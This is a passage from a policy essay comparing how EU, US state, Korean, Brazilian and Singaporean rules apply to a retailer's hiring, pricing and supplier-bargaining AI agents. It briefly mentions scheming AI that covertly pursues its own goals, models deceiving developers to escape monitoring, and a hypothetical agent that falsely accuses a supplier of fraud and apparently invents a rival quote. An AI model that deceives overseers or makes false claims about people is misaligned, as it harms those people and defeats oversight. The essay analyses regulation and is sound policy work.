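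The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have no protection from either company, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank could say it didn't know how the score was calculated. A vendor that rates job applicants for employers might be in the same position. If employers almost never hire anyone its software marks "low", the rating could count as the decision, even though a recruiter signs the rejection.

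It is less clear how the judgment applies when one company both produces and uses the score. The court referred to a third party that relies on the score, and Larkfield's recruiters are not a third party. But an applicant could reasonably argue that he is no better off when the score comes from inside the company. In that case, the recruiter's conduct would matter most. If she rejects everyone who scores below 60 without reading further, Larkfield can hardly say that she made the decision.

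*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment from February 2025, concerns what the company must then explain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had found her not creditworthy enough. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. Larkfield might tell a rejected driver that he would have passed with two more years of experience.

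Under the judgment, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. In Colorado, the deployer may withhold a trade secret and only has to tell the consumer that it has done so. The person affected is better off when somebody other than the company judges whether the secret is real.

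People can also enforce the GDPR themselves by claiming compensation for financial or non-financial harm. They have to prove the harm, which is hard for an applicant who had only a small chance of the job. If a recruiter was genuinely involved in the decision and didn't rely heavily on the score, the rights specific to automated decisions do not apply, though the applicant can still obtain a copy of his data.

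The European Commission proposed reforming Article 22 in November 2025, but in a separate proposal from the AI Act amendment of July 2026, which left the article unchanged. The reform would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Larkfield could then justify automatic rejections more easily, but the applicant would still have the right to human intervention.

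### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines an affected person as someone whose life, physical safety or basic rights an AI product or service significantly affects. Under the act, affected persons should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's output, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. High-impact uses include hiring and loan decisions. But the act's duties fall on businesses that provide AI or offer products and services based on it. Because the duties depend on supplying a product or service, a company that builds a screening agent purely for its own use may have none, even though the applicants fit the definition of affected persons.

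Brazil's bill 2338/2023 is closer to Colorado's approach. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 would give people affected by AI systems a right to know that they are interacting with one and a right to protection from discrimination. If the system is high-risk, they could also ask for an explanation, contest the decision and request human review. The bill lists recruitment as a high-risk use and covers companies that use a system as well as those that supply it.

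### Testing the retailer's agents again

The table applies the three decision-based laws to Larkfield's agents. It assumes that Larkfield is large enough for California's rules to apply and that the people affected are in places the laws cover. The Colorado column uses the substantial-factor test.

| What the agent does | Colorado's act | California's rules | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects applicants without a recruiter | Applies | Apply | Applies |
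| Scores applicants for a recruiter who studies every file | Presumed to apply, but Larkfield may rebut this | Do not apply | Probably doesn't apply, unless she relies heavily on the score |
| Sets individual prices for lamps | Does not apply | Do not apply | Almost never applies |
| Decides alone who can pay for a sofa in instalments | Applies | Apply | Probably applies |
| Bargains with supplier companies | Does not apply | Do not apply | Does not apply |
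| Sets self-employed fitters' pay without human review | Probably doesn't apply | Probably apply | May apply if the fitter depends on Larkfield |

Every answer in the table would be the same whether the company built the agent or bought it. A decision-based law therefore closes the scope gap for in-house agents, at least for the decisions it lists. It also narrows the remedy gap, because the company must tell people that they have rights and how to use them.

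### What still escapes

Most retail prices fall outside all three laws. Colorado and California don't list ordinary goods among their fields. Under the GDPR, a personalised price would have to affect the shopper significantly to be covered. The 2018 guidelines give the example of a price so high that it effectively bars someone from buying, and an extra €20 on a lamp falls far short of that. A law could cover more prices by adding fields or lowering the threshold, but if it required an individual explanation for every discount, Larkfield might have to send millions a year.

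Suppliers that are companies have no rights under these laws, because all three protect individuals. An upholstery workshop could lose most of its income because of one decision by Larkfield's agent and still have no right to an explanation.

These laws also don't cover harm that doesn't come from a decision about an individual. Larkfield's agent falsely linked Nadia, the wood finisher, to fraud, and the workshops decided to drop her, but Larkfield itself made no decision about her. In the EU, she could rely on other parts of the GDPR, which require companies to keep personal data accurate and correct it on request, whether or not anyone has made a decision. Colorado's correction right would not help her because it applies only after an adverse outcome in one of the seven fields.

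Coordinated prices are even further outside the reach of these laws. If two shops' agents stop undercutting each other, every buyer pays more, but neither agent needs personal data to do this, and all shoppers see the same price. No one could ask for an explanation or a review, because nobody was treated worse than anyone else.

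## What else could bring an agent within the rules?

A law could also apply to agents based on how capable the model is, what the company lets the agent do, or the activity or incident the agent is involved in. California and New York have capability rules, but these address catastrophes and would not cover any of Larkfield's three agents. A rule based on an agent's powers would protect suppliers and bystanders, whom decision-based laws like Colorado's leave out, but Singapore's version of such a rule is voluntary. Sector rules are hard to avoid but cover few trades, and incident reports come after the harm. None of these could replace the market trigger, which gives regulators a date and a maker to hold responsible. The most promising option is to keep that trigger for makers and add duties for companies whose agents act on outsiders.

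### Internal use of a very capable model

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its rules on internal use apply to "large" developers of such models, those with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

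The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. For internal use, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal risks. The public can't read these summaries. An analysis by the California Legislature lists this confidentiality among the changes to the bill.

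New York's RAISE Act contains nearly the same duties. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to clarify it, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act's text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) is stricter than California's in some respects. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services, even if the model never leaves the company. The department must also approve any reporting schedule other than a quarterly one. But the act gives individuals no right to sue.

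*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for rules of this kind on a prediction that the most advanced AI systems will first operate inside the companies that develop them, and that some may never be released. A developer whose AI speeds up its own research gains a lead over its rivals and may prefer to keep that AI to itself. The paper warns that a company might unknowingly let a scheming system, which covertly pursues its own goals, do AI research. It also warns that a company might gain enough power, unnoticed, to threaten democratic institutions. The paper recommends that companies test for scheming before internal use, limit who can use these systems, set up oversight bodies, share key information with governments and plan for emergencies. It notes that rules already restrict what companies do internally with dangerous biological agents, new chemicals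 and pesticides.

Duties that start with internal use are hard to enforce because nobody outside the company sees that use begin. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that neither state defines "extensively", so a developer could describe months of daily use as testing. Reports may also fall behind changes to the model. If engineers retrain it and connect new tools every day in February, the system in March may be rather different from the one assessed in January. The state also receives only summaries, without the test data behind them.

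Kwon and Casper also identify a circular problem in a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Act would let officials demand a developer's code and training data, but they would first need to know that the developer had a model worth asking about. New York's filing requirement partly solves this by making large developers identify themselves, although it doesn't reveal which models they run internally.

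These laws don't apply to Larkfield. It may well earn more than $500 million a year, but it hasn't trained a frontier model. Adjusting a rented one would probably not make Larkfield a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use.

Even an AI developer that screened job applicants with its own frontier model would have little to report about the applicants. The acts define catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Unfairly rejecting a million applicants would not meet this definition, and neither would the false accusation against Nadia, the wood finisher.

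California's legislature chose this limit to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Stix and colleagues also leave out small, specialised systems, which they consider less likely to cause severe harm. That exclusion makes sense for preventing catastrophes, but capability is a poor trigger for rules on hiring and pricing, where a modest program can do as much damage as an advanced one.

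### What the company lets the agent do

If Larkfield's bargaining agent had only summarised invoices, it could have confused Nadia with someone else without costing her any work.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions. They criticise the EU AI Act for classifying systems mainly by intended purpose and models by their capabilities, since a company can give an agent new powers without changing either.

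One of their examples is an office shop that Anthropic's model Claude ran. After Anthropic improved the model and its oversight, the shop did much better in the company's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates why a test in one setting may reveal little about another.

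The paper recommends that regulators look at the environments agents work in and make more use of contract, tort and financial law, but it doesn't draft a rule based on agents' permissions. It also notes that California and New York avoid some of the AI Act's difficulties by basing their rules on the developer, though those rules may miss capable agents that smaller companies build or use.

Singapore has a more practical model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) is for organisations that use agents, whether they build them in-house or buy them, so it covers all three ways in which Larkfield might get an agent. Singapore's digital ministry announced the framework at Davos in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, published a revised version in May.

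IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. For example, an agent might be able to read a database but not change it. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. A person might approve every action, only critical steps such as payments above a set amount, or none at all, though someone may still check the agent's work afterwards.

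Larkfield's bargaining agent belongs in that middle group because it can close deals worth up to €25,000 on its own. The screening and pricing agents work without approval. Another factor in the framework is how easily someone could reverse an action. Larkfield can refund an excessive price, but it can't easily give an applicant a job that someone else has taken. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* lists the other factors, which include how much error the field can tolerate and whether the agent handles sensitive data. It also says organisations should give an agent access only to the tools and data it needs.

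The framework is guidance, like the non-binding AI frameworks that Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes. A legislator could use the same ideas to set when a law applies. It might apply when an agent can, without a person's approval, send messages to outsiders, commit more than €5,000 or take an action that an outsider can't reverse. Such a law would cover Nadia's case and the upholstery workshop's, even though the workshop is a company and nobody made a decision about Nadia.

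It would also cover an agent that only reminds customers about deliveries, so the duties for simply sending messages would have to be light. The spending limit would also be easy to avoid. Larkfield's agent could split a €24,000 order into five of €4,800, unless the law counted everything the agent agreed with one supplier in a month.

Companies could also hire people to approve whatever the agent proposes. IMDA recommends monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take, and a regulator could use the same figures to detect this. If a Larkfield recruiter approved 900 rejections in half an hour, she spent an average of two seconds on each, and the company could hardly argue that she had considered them.

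The biggest gap in this approach is software with no powers, such as a program that only shows a recruiter a score. Colorado's law handles this case better.

A more radical idea is to let the people whom an agent affects control its powers. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes doing this through computing power. Supporters and opponents of an agent each contribute units of a special currency, and the agent may run only if support exceeds opposition by a set margin. To stop wealthy participants from dominating, the formula adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 units each count for (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, while a single opponent who gives 36 units counts for 36.

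The paper limits its proposal to agents with a definable community and reversible effects, and suggests that a regulator might have to impose it. Larkfield's suppliers could form such a community, but the proposal would serve Nadia badly, because five workshops that liked the agent's quick replies could outvote her even if she were the only one it had ruined.

### The activity and the incident

Some laws apply to an activity regardless of the tools a company uses for it. A US lender that refuses someone credit must give her the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, whether a clerk or an agent made the decision. Many US states forbid unfairly discriminatory car insurance rates and require insurers to file their rates with a regulator. Discrimination law covers employers in much the same way, and the new laws on personalised prices cover sellers.

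A company can escape these laws only by leaving the business, not by building its agent in-house or adding a human reviewer. Lenders and insurers also have regulators that know their industries and can inspect them without waiting for a complaint. They can add guidance on AI to rules that companies already follow. Conventus Law mentions proposed guidelines in Singapore on how financial institutions should manage AI risks, including those from agents.

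Most businesses, however, have no such regulator. If Larkfield lends a customer the money for a sofa, it may come under lending rules, but no authority supervises how furniture shops bargain with upholsterers. Rules for human staff also may not address how software differs from them. For example, a lender can explain each refusal accurately without testing whether its agent refuses one group more often.

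An incident could also bring an agent within the rules, though later than the other possible triggers. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours in ordinary cases. Both definitions cover deaths and injuries from a loss of control, as well as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Developers must report this kind of deception even if it hasn't hurt anyone, which is unusual for a duty of this type, but Larkfield's agents are very unlikely to cause such an incident.

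The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. Its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory hiring could count. The duty to report falls on providers of high-risk systems "placed on the Union market", so, read literally, it leaves out a screening agent that Larkfield built for itself. As a deployer, Larkfield would still have to inform the authorities if it identified such an incident.

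A more basic problem with incident duties is that a company may never notice everyday harm. When an agent passes older applicants less often than younger ones, nothing visibly goes wrong on any particular day. Larkfield also has no reason to learn that two workshops dropped Nadia. If a duty starts when the company discovers the harm, the company has an incentive not to look. New York's wording is slightly better, because the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

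Outsiders could supply the missing information. Both state laws let members of the public report incidents, but the responsible office must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. For agents like Larkfield's, the public's reports should probably take priority, since the outsider often notices the harm first.

### Comparing the triggers

The table shows how each trigger would work if it were the only one in a law. It is based on the assumption that Larkfield built its three agents itself, and it includes Nadia as a fourth case.

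| Trigger | Cases it covers | Harms it misses | Harmless uses it catches | How to avoid it | Timing | Cost to small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market | None | Harm from in-house agents | Products that never affect outsiders | Build in-house | Before harm | Low for buyers, high for makers |
| Important decision about a person | Screening | Most prices, supplier deals, false statements | Routine decisions with little at stake | Keep a person in the process | Notice before, explanation after | Moderate |
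| Internal use of a very capable model | None | Nearly all everyday harm | Safe research with large models | Train below the threshold | Before harm | None |
| Power given to the agent | All four | Bad advice that a person follows | Reminders and small refunds | Split tasks or add token approvals | Before harm | Low if duties rise with power |
| Regulated activity | Screening, and pricing in some places | Harm in unregulated trades | Few | Leave the business | Before and after harm | Often part of existing costs |
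| Serious incident | Any that the company discovers | Hidden or gradual harm | False alarms | Don't look | After harm | Low until something goes wrong |

A test based on an agent's power would cover the most agents, but its boundary is also the least certain. Larkfield can tell from an invoice whether it has sold an agent. It is harder to tell whether a new connection to the email system has given the agent a legally important power, and the answer may change every week. This uncertainty would burden small firms without lawyers the most.

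### Why the market trigger is worth keeping

Everyone involved in a sale can tell that it has happened, and when. Kwon and Casper criticize rules that start only at release, but they acknowledge that users, researchers, journalists and competitors notice a released system's faults whether or not the company reports them. Authorities can also order a maker to withdraw a faulty product from every customer at once.

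A vendor can also do the work once for all its customers. Suppose 200 shops buy the same screening agent, and a thorough test costs €20,000. If the vendor runs the test once, the cost is €100 per shop. If every shop repeats it, they spend €4 million in total and learn mostly the same things. Only the vendor can fix a fault in the software. Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar point about models. For example, stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable than asking each company that builds an agent on it to add its own filter.

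A law with many triggers could also make the same company answer to several authorities for one agent. Larkfield might have to file a technical document with a product regulator, an impact assessment with a privacy regulator and a list of permissions with a third office. A company with that much paperwork might put too little effort into supervising the agent.

These are convincing reasons to give makers duties when they supply an agent, but they don't justify leaving users without duties, because some risks appear only in use. The vendor doesn't know Larkfield's cut-off score or the wording of its job postings. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise find that a model's maker can't foresee every risk from the tools and settings that others add later.

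Rules that apply only to agents placed on the market also give companies a reason to build their own, although the EU AI Act removes most of this incentive by covering systems that companies build for their own use.

### Duties for makers and users together

A better law could divide duties between the vendors that supply agents and the companies that use them. A vendor would test its agent, document the agent's limits, and build in a log and a way to stop it. A company that lets an agent act on outsiders would give its name and a contact address, keep the agent's instructions and messages for a fixed time, and investigate complaints. It would have to provide local testing, explanations and human review only if the agent made important decisions about people or could commit large sums. A company that built its own agent would have both sets of duties from the agent's first live use, including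 any pilot that affected real people.

The EU AI Act and Colorado's law already give separate duties to makers and users, but most of the user's duties apply only to a list of important uses. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems for human oversight but doesn't clearly require users to carry out those oversight measures. A stop button doesn't help if nobody at Larkfield is ready to press it, so the user's duties should include operating the controls that the maker supplies.

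The division works well for the screening agent. If Larkfield bought it, the vendor would do the general testing, and Larkfield would check its own pass rates and explain rejections. The upholstery workshop would gain less, but still something useful. Larkfield would have had to keep the agent's messages and to investigate when the workshop suspected that a rival's quote of €94 was made up. The workshop would have these rights even though it is a company.

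Nadia would still depend on a workshop to tell her about the emails. But each email would carry an address for complaints, and once she complained, Larkfield would have to correct the accusation. The law could also make complaints trigger the duty to report incidents. If three people complained within a year that the agent had confused them with someone else, Larkfield would have to tell a regulator, even if it had never looked for such errors itself.

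Agents built from several companies' components are harder to bring within the rules. The screening agent might run on one company's model, use another's background checks and follow Larkfield's instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the makers of such tools often have no role under the AI Act, although an agent's abilities and risks may depend on them. If every company had the same duty, each would rely on the others to carry it out. It would be better to assign each task to the company that can do it. The model's developer would disclose known weaknesses, the background-check firm would correct wrong records, and Larkfield would answer to the applicant for the result.

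Small firms could manage the basic duties if vendors built the necessary features into their products. A florist with four employees could buy a customer-service agent with the contact line and log already switched on, and would mainly have to answer complaints. But a general exemption for small firms would be a mistake. SB 53's revenue threshold makes sense because training a frontier model is expensive, but a recruitment agency with 30 employees can reject as many applicants as Larkfield. The number of people affected and the amount at stake are better measures of the harm an agent can do than the firm's size.

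The same measures could decide who has to register. A public list of every shop's chatbot would be too long for anyone to check. Suppose instead that a company had to file a short statement only if its agents made more than 10,000 important decisions a year. Larkfield would be on the list because of its 40,000 rejections, and the florist would not. A regulator would then know which companies to check before anybody complained.

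Price coordination between two shops' agents would still mostly go undetected, because each shop could test its own agent, keep its records and answer every complaint without finding a fault. Only an authority that can examine both agents together is likely to discover it.
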